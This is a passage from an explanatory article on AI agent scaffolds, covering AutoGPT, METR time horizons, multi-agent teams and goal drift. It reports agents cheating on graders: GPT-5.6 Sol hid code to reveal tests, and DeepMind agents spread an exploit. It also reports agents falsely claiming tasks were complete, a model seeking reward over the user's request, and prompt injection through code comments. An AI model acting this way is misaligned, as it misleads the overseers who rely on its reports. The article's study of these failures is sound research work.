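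AutoGPT's plan was only text in the model's reply, and the model could ignore or rewrite it on the next turn. BabyAGI's program instead runs whichever task is at the top of the queue. BabyAGI is closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow, because the code fixes the sequence of calls and the model only fills in the tasks. It has no equivalent of AutoGPT's `task_complete`, and none of its three prompts tells the model to check whether the objective has been met.

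LangChain makes software for building agents, and its *BabyAGI User Guide* includes a sample run of its own version of BabyAGI. The objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco. The first two tasks each produced five new ones, leaving nine in the queue. One was to compare the day's temperatures with historical averages, which the user hadn't asked for. The run stopped at the user's limit of three tasks without producing a report.

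The model also had no access to weather data. For the second task, it wrote that it had gathered data and that temperatures would range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. For the third, it gave a range of 60 to 70. The code helps explain the contradiction. It saved each result, but when it looked up earlier tasks for the execution prompt, it returned only their names. The prompt therefore indicated that temperature data had been gathered but didn't include the data.

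Nakajima's original had no tools either, but Kahn notes that other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet. LangChain's *BabyAGI* page explains that without tools the program creates a list of tasks but doesn't get concrete results.

### How the runs went wrong

AutoGPT's best-known failure was getting stuck in a loop. Xiao cites users who left it running overnight and found it still repeating itself. One likely cause is lost memory. In Abid's copy, the main loop used a limit of 4,000 tokens, although the default settings allowed 8,000 for GPT-4. The fixed prompt took up roughly 1,000 tokens and a typical reply about 300, so only a few turns fit if their results were long. Once a failed attempt dropped out of the context, the model might receive nearly the same prompt as before it and, at the default temperature of 0, would probably output the same command again. Similarity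 search could retrieve the failed attempt but was not guaranteed to.

Xiao instead blames the short list of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking problems into parts. The two explanations are compatible. The model fails when it lacks a suitable command, then repeats the attempt because it has no record of the failure.

The code could also cause repetition. If the scaffold couldn't extract anything from a malformed reply, it kept the command from the previous turn and, in continuous mode, ran it again.

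According to the forum post, the scaffold could also waste space by repeating replies. It saved each reply and its result to long-term memory, and also kept the reply in the conversation history. Both went into the next prompt, so the same reply could appear twice. The author considered this fairly minor and thought they might have missed some code that removes duplicates. But with a limit of 4,000 tokens, even a few repeated replies could push out useful information.

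Helper agents, by contrast, received too little text. The scaffold sent a helper only the prompt the main model wrote for it. Idea Generator's prompt mentioned flowers "and their meanings" but left out the list from the web search, so the helper had to rely on what GPT-3.5 already knew. Adding a field for earlier results fixed this. The post then describes a new version without helpers, which made about half as many model calls. A helper had no tools and made one call per message, so it could do little that the main model couldn't do itself.

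Errors were also hard to tell apart from facts. When a helper replied, the scaffold recorded that the command had "returned" the text, just as it did for a file or a web search. Anything the helper had made up therefore looked like an observation in later prompts. BabyAGI likewise stored its invented temperatures in its database. Mistakes like these can build up over a long run.

### What a run cost

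Xiao estimated the cost at April 2023 prices, assuming that every step filled GPT-4's 8,000-token window and that 80% of the tokens were input:

| | Tokens | Price per 1,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6,400 | $0.03 | $0.192 |
| Output | 1,600 | $0.06 | $0.096 |
| One step | 8,000 | | $0.288 |
| 50 steps | 400,000 | | $14.40 |

Xiao considered 50 steps typical for a small task. The estimate is probably too high for the version that Abid copied. At 4,000 tokens per step, including 300 output tokens, 50 steps would cost about $6.45, plus the cost of any helpers.

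Either amount could be reasonable for a useful result, but AutoGPT had no way to turn a successful run into a procedure it could reuse. Xiao points out that a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe would have to pay the full price again for a Thanksgiving one. The project description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, warns that the program may not perform well in complex business situations and asks anyone who finds that it does to share their results.

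### Tests on shopping and household tasks

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, ran agents modelled on AutoGPT on two of the tests used for ReAct. They used 50 shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated shop, and 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text game. For comparison, they also tested models trained to imitate human or expert behaviour on each test.

| Model | WebShop | ALFWorld |
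|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Trained by imitation | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero on WebShop because it couldn't produce replies in the required format. GPT-4's lead over the trained model on WebShop was less than one task, which is too small to be meaningful. Its lead on ALFWorld was much larger, even though GPT-4 had only 35 steps per game and the trained model had 50. The agents did poorly when the prompt only described the tools, so the researchers added one to three examples of using them. ReAct's best prompt had reached 71% on ALFWorld with PaLM, an older model, but that prompt included complete solutions to similar tasks.

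The results also show that letting the model end the run was unreliable. With GPT-3.5, the agent reported completing 86.6% of the ALFWorld games but solved only 7.5%. With GPT-4, it reported completing 58.2% and solved 48.5%.

Yang and colleagues then added a suggestion from the trained model to each prompt. On WebShop, this raised GPT-4's score from 24% to 30%, and five suggestions raised it to 32%. On ALFWorld, the trained model often got stuck repeating an action, and its suggestions reduced the number of games GPT-3.5 solved from ten to four. GPT-4 ignored most of the bad suggestions and solved 69 games, up from 65 without suggestions.

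### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, an AutoGPT user created an agent called ChaosGPT. Its goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. It reportedly searched for information about nuclear weapons and posted insulting tweets about humanity.

ChaosGPT's user had written its goals in the part of the prompt where Story-GPT had a story about flowers, so the episode isn't evidence about whether an agent can develop its own goals. ChaosGPT used AutoGPT's commands to search the web and tweet, but it had no means of doing what its goals described. Similar agents running on GPT-4 failed to buy the right product in three quarters of the WebShop tasks.

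### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent in 2026, has the same basic loop. Grootendorst describes its October 2026 version as a coding agent with a personal-assistant layer on top.

| Part | AutoGPT, 2023 | OpenClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | The user enters a goal in a terminal | The user sends a message in a chat app, or a schedule starts the agent |
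| Actions | About 20 fixed commands | Reading, editing and running code, plus connections to other services |
| Memory | Similarity search over past replies and results | Personal memory kept for the user |
| Model | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 | The user's choice of model |

Agents' relationship with the user has changed most since AutoGPT, whose prompt ruled out help from the user and gave the agent no way to ask a question. The new version described in the forum post has an `ask` command. When told to find a nearby plumber, the agent asked where the user lived, searched for plumbers there and returned a phone number. An agent in a chat app can ask such questions in ordinary conversation. It also doesn't need to run continuously to be useful, because a message or a schedule can start it again.

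An agent that can run code can also save a working procedure as a script and reuse it, which would avoid paying twice for nearly the same recipe.

Other improvements came from the models and the companies that serve them. AutoGPT needed code to repair malformed JSON and a table that mapped wrong command names to the right ones, such as `search` to `google`. Both are now largely unnecessary because models are trained on tool calls and APIs enforce strict formats. Reasoning models also don't need separate fields for reasoning and criticism. Context windows have grown from 8,000 tokens to about a million, so a 50-step run usually fits in full. The 320,000 input tokens in Xiao's estimate cost $9.60 with GPT-4 and would cost $3.20 with GPT-6 Astra, or far less with caching.

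Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was AutoGPT's main weakness. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same scaffold multiplied the ALFWorld score by more than six. But a better model doesn't fix every design fault. An OpenClaw agent can still lose an instruction when its context becomes too long, as apparently happened in the inbox incident of February 2026. Sub-agents still depend on the main agent to pass on what they need, as Idea Generator did.

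## Long runs and teams of agents

AutoGPT's runs often broke down within a few dozen steps. In 2026, agents work for hours or days on one project, sometimes in teams of dozens. Longer runs create more chances for mistakes, and in a team, one agent's mistake can spread to the others' work. How far an agent or team can get depends largely on whether something catches errors before later work builds on them.

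### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the result. The run then succeeds with probability

**pⁿ**

If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, an agent has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task when each step is 99% reliable, and a 90% chance when each is 99.9% reliable. If p is the probability that a step succeeds, the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/(1 - p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets an agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

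Real agents can do better than this because they repair some of their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and a 100-step run succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Repairs take extra steps and depend on feedback, such as a failing test that reveals a bug. An agent that misread the request may get no such feedback.

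Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent's steps never fail on 90% of tasks but fail 10% of the time on the others, for an average reliability of 99% per step. If every task took 100 steps, the agent would complete 90% of them and almost always fail the others, however often it tried. A missing tool or a misunderstood instruction can cause this pattern because it affects every step of the run.

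Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the 2025 study of long, simple tasks, found that models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it.

### Time horizons

Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because one agent may take a single step to write a program that takes another agent 30. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

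The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the work, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals are new to the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the code.

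Each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)**

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and b = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

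The estimates have grown greatly since 2023. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | Release or test | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | n/a |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | n/a |
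| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | n/a |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | n/a |

The intervals are wide because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to show where the best models start to fail. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

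The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on how METR treats cheating. METR (2026) tested the model in a ReAct scaffold and detected more cheating than with any other public model. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The 11.3 hours in the table counts attempts that involved cheating as failures. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

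METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of the best models now doubles about every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, so the figure of "about a work week" is less reliable than the earlier figures.

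The update also included a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff rated none of the designs good enough, though the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came close.

### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the work, measured in human time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It leads to

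**P(success) = 2^(-t/h)**

which is the formula for radioactive decay, with the time horizon h as the half-life. It is also the error arithmetic above with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed 25% of the time on two-hour tasks and 6% on four-hour tasks. To reach 99%, it would need tasks shorter than a minute.

Ord gave up this model in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added one parameter, k:

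**P(success) = 2^(-(t/h)ᵏ)**

With k = 1, this is the constant-hazard model. With k below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, while the human value was about 0.37. The formula gives these success rates:

| Task length | Constant hazard | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
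| 1/4 of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

So a person would do better than an agent with the same horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Newer models have longer horizons, but k has hardly changed.

The data don't establish that an agent gets more reliable the longer it works, because they compare different tasks and don't record when in a run the agent went wrong. A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, a 73% success rate on one-hour tasks would imply less than 1% on 16-hour tasks.

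METR's results show this kind of mix. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the last group.

For many practical uses, the important figure is the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, but the evidence for it is very weak. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's does. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because estimating it would require many more very short tasks.

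### Horizons on real work

Much real work lacks the clear instructions and scoring program that come with benchmark tasks. OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by the autumn of 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models.

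A curve like METR's drawn through the 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. These estimates are rough because they rest on two points, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for 80% success, using more of OpenAI's data and adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam's figure for Google is nine minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

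Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can be left alone in an office. But part of the gap arises because the two are measured differently. METR times people who have never seen the project, and an expert who knows it may need only a tenth as long. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

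### Handing over between sessions

Work that lasts for days usually outgrows one context window. The scaffold can compact the context or start a new session whose only record of the earlier work is the files the last session left. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 guide, describes a scaffold built around handing work over through files.

Anthropic's engineers saw agents try to build a whole application at once, run out of context halfway and leave broken, undocumented code. Agents in later sessions sometimes saw that a lot had already been built and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as done without testing them as a user would.

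The solution begins with a set-up session that has its own prompt. The agent writes a script that starts the application, a progress file for notes, and a list of every feature the finished product needs. It saves all of this in git, a system that records each version of a project. For a copy of Anthropic's chat website, the list had more than 200 entries, along these lines:

```json
{
  "description": "The New chat button opens an empty conversation",
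  "steps": ["Open the main page", "Click New chat",
            "Check that the conversation is empty"],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every later session follows the same routine:

1. Read the progress file and the recent git history.
2. Start the application and check that the basic functions still work.
3. Choose one unfinished feature and build it.
4. Test it in a browser and, if it works, change `passes` to `true`.
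5. Save the new version in git and update the progress file.

The prompt forbids the agent from deleting or rewriting entries, so it can't finish the project by shortening the list. The engineers chose JSON because the model was less likely to make unwanted changes to it than to ordinary text.

Working this way limits how far an error can spread. If each of 200 features has a 99% chance of working and nobody checks them, the chance that all of them work is 13%. If a test catches each failure and the next session restarts from the last good version, the project needs only about two extra sessions. But the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes, which is why Anthropic later assigned testing to a separate evaluator.

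Some developers use a much simpler method, nicknamed "Ralph Wiggum", in which a script restarts the agent whenever it stops. The files hold all the progress, so each new session can continue from them. Improvements in models made Anthropic's context resets unnecessary, and may do the same for other elaborate hand-overs.

### Three ways to organize a team

In the most common design, a lead agent divides the task, gives the parts to workers and combines their results. Claude Code has offered such teams since February 2026. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes teammates that research, debug and build at the same time while the lead coordinates them. Sub-agents used to save context are a small version of the same design.

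Agents can also work together without a lead. An engineer at Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Each copy ran in an endless loop, with a prompt to work out what to do next. To claim a task, an agent wrote a file to a shared folder, which kept the others from starting the same task. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that stopped every shell on its machine.

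A third option is best-of-n selection, in which several agents attempt the whole task separately. The agents don't need to communicate, but no single attempt becomes easier.

The compiler project shows why peers need work that can be split up. At first, hundreds of small tests were failing, and each agent could take a different one. Then the agents moved on to compiling Linux, a single huge program. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. The engineer solved this by using an established compiler for most of the Linux files and the new compiler for a random selection, so that different agents met different bugs.

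Even when agents can split up a task, the part they can't split limits how much faster they finish. If a fifth of the work has to be done in order, 16 agents finish at most four times as fast as one.

### When a team beats a single agent

Anthropic's 2025 article *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test of research questions. Such questions are easy to divide, since workers can look up different companies at the same time. But Anthropic's teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from using nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

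A fairer test gives the team and the single agent the same token budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 study led by Google researchers, did this for 180 combinations of model, task and team design. On financial analysis, a team with a lead agent scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step uses up materials that later steps may need, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. With a fixed budget, messages between agents leave fewer tokens for the work, and they help little on a sequential task.

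When a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents tended to help little or do harm. By the study's measure, agents that worked independently amplified errors about 17 times, while teams with a lead agent amplified them about 4 times, presumably because the lead could catch some errors before combining the results. The study's formula for predicting a team's performance explains only about half of the variation, so it is more useful as a rule of thumb than for designing a particular team.

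*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in the records of team runs and sorts them into three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and weak checking of results. In some breakdowns, agents withheld information a teammate needed or ignored what a teammate had told them. AutoGPT's Idea Generator failed in much the same way when it never received the list of flower meanings. A stronger model may not fix this, because an agent can't use information it never received.

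### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s, so the agents' task was to write the argument, and everything it depends on, in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes the project as the work of dozens of agents under one researcher.

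The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. The code is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. Anthropic puts the output at about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem. The agents used an internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

Two DAPLab members and two other researchers had built Prove2Me, the platform that coordinated the work. It stores the project as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The main branches followed Wiles's argument, with three large theorems that the agents had to prove on the way to the final one. An agent could take any unproved statement while others worked elsewhere in the tree.

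Prove2Me keeps each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof. An agent needs only the statement to use a theorem, so Lean doesn't have to process the proof again each time. Every statement also has a description in plain English, which agents can search to check whether someone has already proved what they need. Otherwise, in a project of 29,500 theorems, dozens of agents could easily prove the same thing several times.

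Very little work divides this neatly. A Lean statement leaves no doubt about what a worker has to deliver, and the checker rejects a wrong proof before anyone builds on it. Without a checker, even if each theorem had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 29,500 were right would be less than one in six trillion.

The checker can't verify that a statement is the one the researchers meant. A badly chosen statement for an intermediate theorem could waste time but couldn't make the final result false. Anthropic compared the final theorem's statement with the version already in Mathlib and ran the proof through a second, independent checker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps.

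### Cheating that spreads

A team of agents with a faulty checker can go wrong quickly. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems, an automatic grader and a shared library of useful findings (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents correctly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a way to trick the grader. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the trick under competitive pressure.

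About 24% of the agents resisted by checking the fake proofs, warning their peers, filing complaints or proposing stricter verification, according to the technology site tbreak. None of this stopped the cheating, because the scaffold gave them no way to block a submission.

DeepMind's case study can't show how much the agents influenced each other. Many of them might have cheated alone if they had known the trick, but they didn't have to find it themselves because it reached them through the library and later through direct messages.

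A scaffold could therefore check each result with a separate verifier before adding it to the library. It could also let an agent that finds a fake proof block that proof until a person or another program has checked it. Agents could still send each other the trick directly unless the scaffold also screened their messages.

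## Why scaffolded agents pursue goals

A language model runs only when a program calls it, but in a scaffold it can work on one project for days, find ways around obstacles and resume after an interruption. The scaffold's loop of repeated calls accounts for most of this persistence. Researchers disagree about whether the goal is in the prompt, the scaffold, a character that the model plays, or the model's weights. The answer matters for safety because a user can read and edit a prompt but not a model's weights.

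### How the loop produces goal pursuit

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to make the shop's front page load in under two seconds.

1. The scaffold includes this goal in every call.
2. A speed test returns 3.4 seconds. The context now contains both the target and the current value, so it shows how much is left to do.
3. The model outputs a step that would plausibly help, such as compressing the product photos. This is a sub-goal that the owner never mentioned.
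4. The scaffold keeps the sub-goal in the context or in a notes file, so later calls carry on with the photos instead of starting again.
5. The next test returns 2.6 seconds, and the cycle repeats. After the agent removes an unused script, the page loads in 1.9 seconds. The model makes no further tool call, and the loop ends.

A scaffolded agent can pursue a goal across many model calls. Each call only continues a text that states the goal and describes the current situation, and the likely continuation is a sensible next step. Models are good at this because their training text contains many examples of people working out what to do next. Reinforcement learning has since rewarded steps that led to finished tasks.

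A thermostat also compares a reading with a target, but it has only one response. The agent could try something else if the photos were already compressed, and the same scaffold would produce different steps if the owner asked for a page that blind customers can use. This flexibility is the main reason to call the behaviour goal-directed.

Each part of the loop contributes something different, as removing them one at a time makes clear:

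| Part removed | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The goal in each call | Later calls continue whatever the recent text suggests, such as compressing every photo on the site |
| Observations | The agent can't tell whether a step worked |
| The model's choice of sub-goals | The system is a fixed workflow, which fails at any obstacle the programmer didn't foresee |
| Memory of earlier steps | The agent repeats itself, as AutoGPT did |
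| The loop | The model writes a plan and nothing carries it out |
| A good stopping rule | The agent stops at 2.6 seconds or keeps working after 1.9 |

The first row needs a qualification, because an agent's earlier actions can keep it pursuing a goal that is no longer in the prompt. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize the profits of a simulated investment fund. After 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the original instructions to make low carbon emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently carried on maximizing profit, with 15 steps of profit-seeking trades still in their context.

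### Four views of where the goal is

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained to predict text is not itself an agent. It is more like a physics engine, which can simulate a falling ball without being one. A character in the text may have goals, but the model could simulate a character with the opposite goals just as well.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. The researchers therefore describe a model as maintaining a range of possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows.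 They warn that a model with tools can still do real harm if it plays a character bent on survival.

On this view, the model takes its role from the agent's prompt and trajectory. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) gives a statistical version, in which an agent infers its role from the evidence in its context and misbehaves when the inference falls back on a generic objective instead of the role's own.

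A second view is that the goal is in the program around the model. Beren Millidge's *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* (2023) compares the model to a processor, the context window to working memory and the scaffold to software. On this comparison, the model would no more have goals of its own than a processor does. Seth Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) instead compares the whole system to a human mind. It describes the model as one component, alongside memory and planning, of a system whose main goal someone has written in plain language.

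The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) that scaffolded agents can have beliefs and desires, stored as text. In their view, a sentence in an agent's memory can count as a desire if it combines with other stored sentences to produce action, much as a person's desires combine with beliefs. One of their examples is the simulated town from *Generative Agents*, whose characters keep their memories and plans as ordinary sentences.

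Finally, training may give a model goals of its own, which it brings to any scaffold. These could be goals that developers intended, such as protecting users' privacy, or side effects of training.

The views overlap, but they suggest different ways to change what an agent pursues. If the goal is stored text, editing that text should be enough to change it. If the model plays a role, other cues about the role, including the agent's own past behaviour, should also affect what it pursues. If training instilled the goal, the agent should show it even when the prompt conflicts with it.

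### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built the simulated fund that Menon and colleagues later reused. The agent manages a portfolio, and its assigned goal is either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions. The available stocks force a choice between the two. The agent also receives emails and news articles that push it towards the other goal, but no direct instruction to switch.

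The drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the share of the budget that goes into stocks matching the assigned goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should spend the whole budget on it greatly reduced the drift.

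In a harder version, the agent must first pursue profits as a means of reducing emissions later, then notice when the fund reaches a certain size and switch back. This tests whether a sub-goal can replace the goal it was meant to serve. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. All the models were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

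Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. If the distance between the goal and the current step caused it, meaningless filler of the same length should cause it too, but it mostly didn't. The researchers then replaced the agent's own messages with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these messages. They took this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. This second result is hard to interpret because an agent that copies nonsense also stops making valid tool calls, which gives it the highest possible drift score even though it isn't pursuing the rival goal. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

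The third explanation was that some models are better at reminding themselves of the original goal while they pursue the temporary one. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude's steps than after its own, and Claude began to drift after GPT-4o mini's steps. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained, so this explanation has only limited support.

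Newer models resist the pressure much better. Menon and colleagues found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Inherited drift is a practical problem for long projects, where one agent often continues another's work.

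Some of the measured drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Moving away from an assigned goal also isn't always bad. In another of Menon and colleagues' experiments, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, and they counted as drifting if they gave in to messages urging them to treat the sickest first. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no agreed way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation.

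Drift is also hard to catch during a run. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it builds up from actions that each look plausible. A final check may detect the problem only after the agent has done most of the work.

These experiments support the role-playing view to some extent, since a record of past behaviour can outweigh the written goal. They are awkward for a simple version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view, because the behaviour changed while the written goal stayed the same. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the whole trajectory counts as the agent's beliefs and desires. That may be right, but then the written goal alone isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

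### When the prompt conflicts with training

Agents drift more readily towards some goals than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout. The rule favoured security or privacy in some runs, and speed, convenience or more useful data in others, for example by telling the agent to write passwords directly into the code. Comments in the code argued against whichever rule the agent had.

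When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely broke the rule that favoured security over speed. When the rule was to keep users' personal data in the output, GPT-5 mini followed it if the comments were absent but almost always broke it if they were present. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry in two of the three pairs of values. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy.

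The scaffold and the written rules were the same for all three models, so the differences between them must come from training. Arike and colleagues had also noticed, while designing their emails, that messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train into models.

This doesn't prove that the models hold privacy as a goal the way a person might. Some of the comments claimed that auditors had found a critical violation or that the legal department had forbidden the practice. A conscientious employee might also reconsider after reading that. But the agents couldn't check these claims, so anyone who can add a comment to the code could use a false one to override the developer's instructions, which is a form of prompt injection that exploits a model's good values.

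### Reward-seeking

Training can also instil goals that developers don't want. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what the developer intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The two tendencies look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

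Sometimes a model's reasoning makes its reward-seeking obvious. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* describes a case in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

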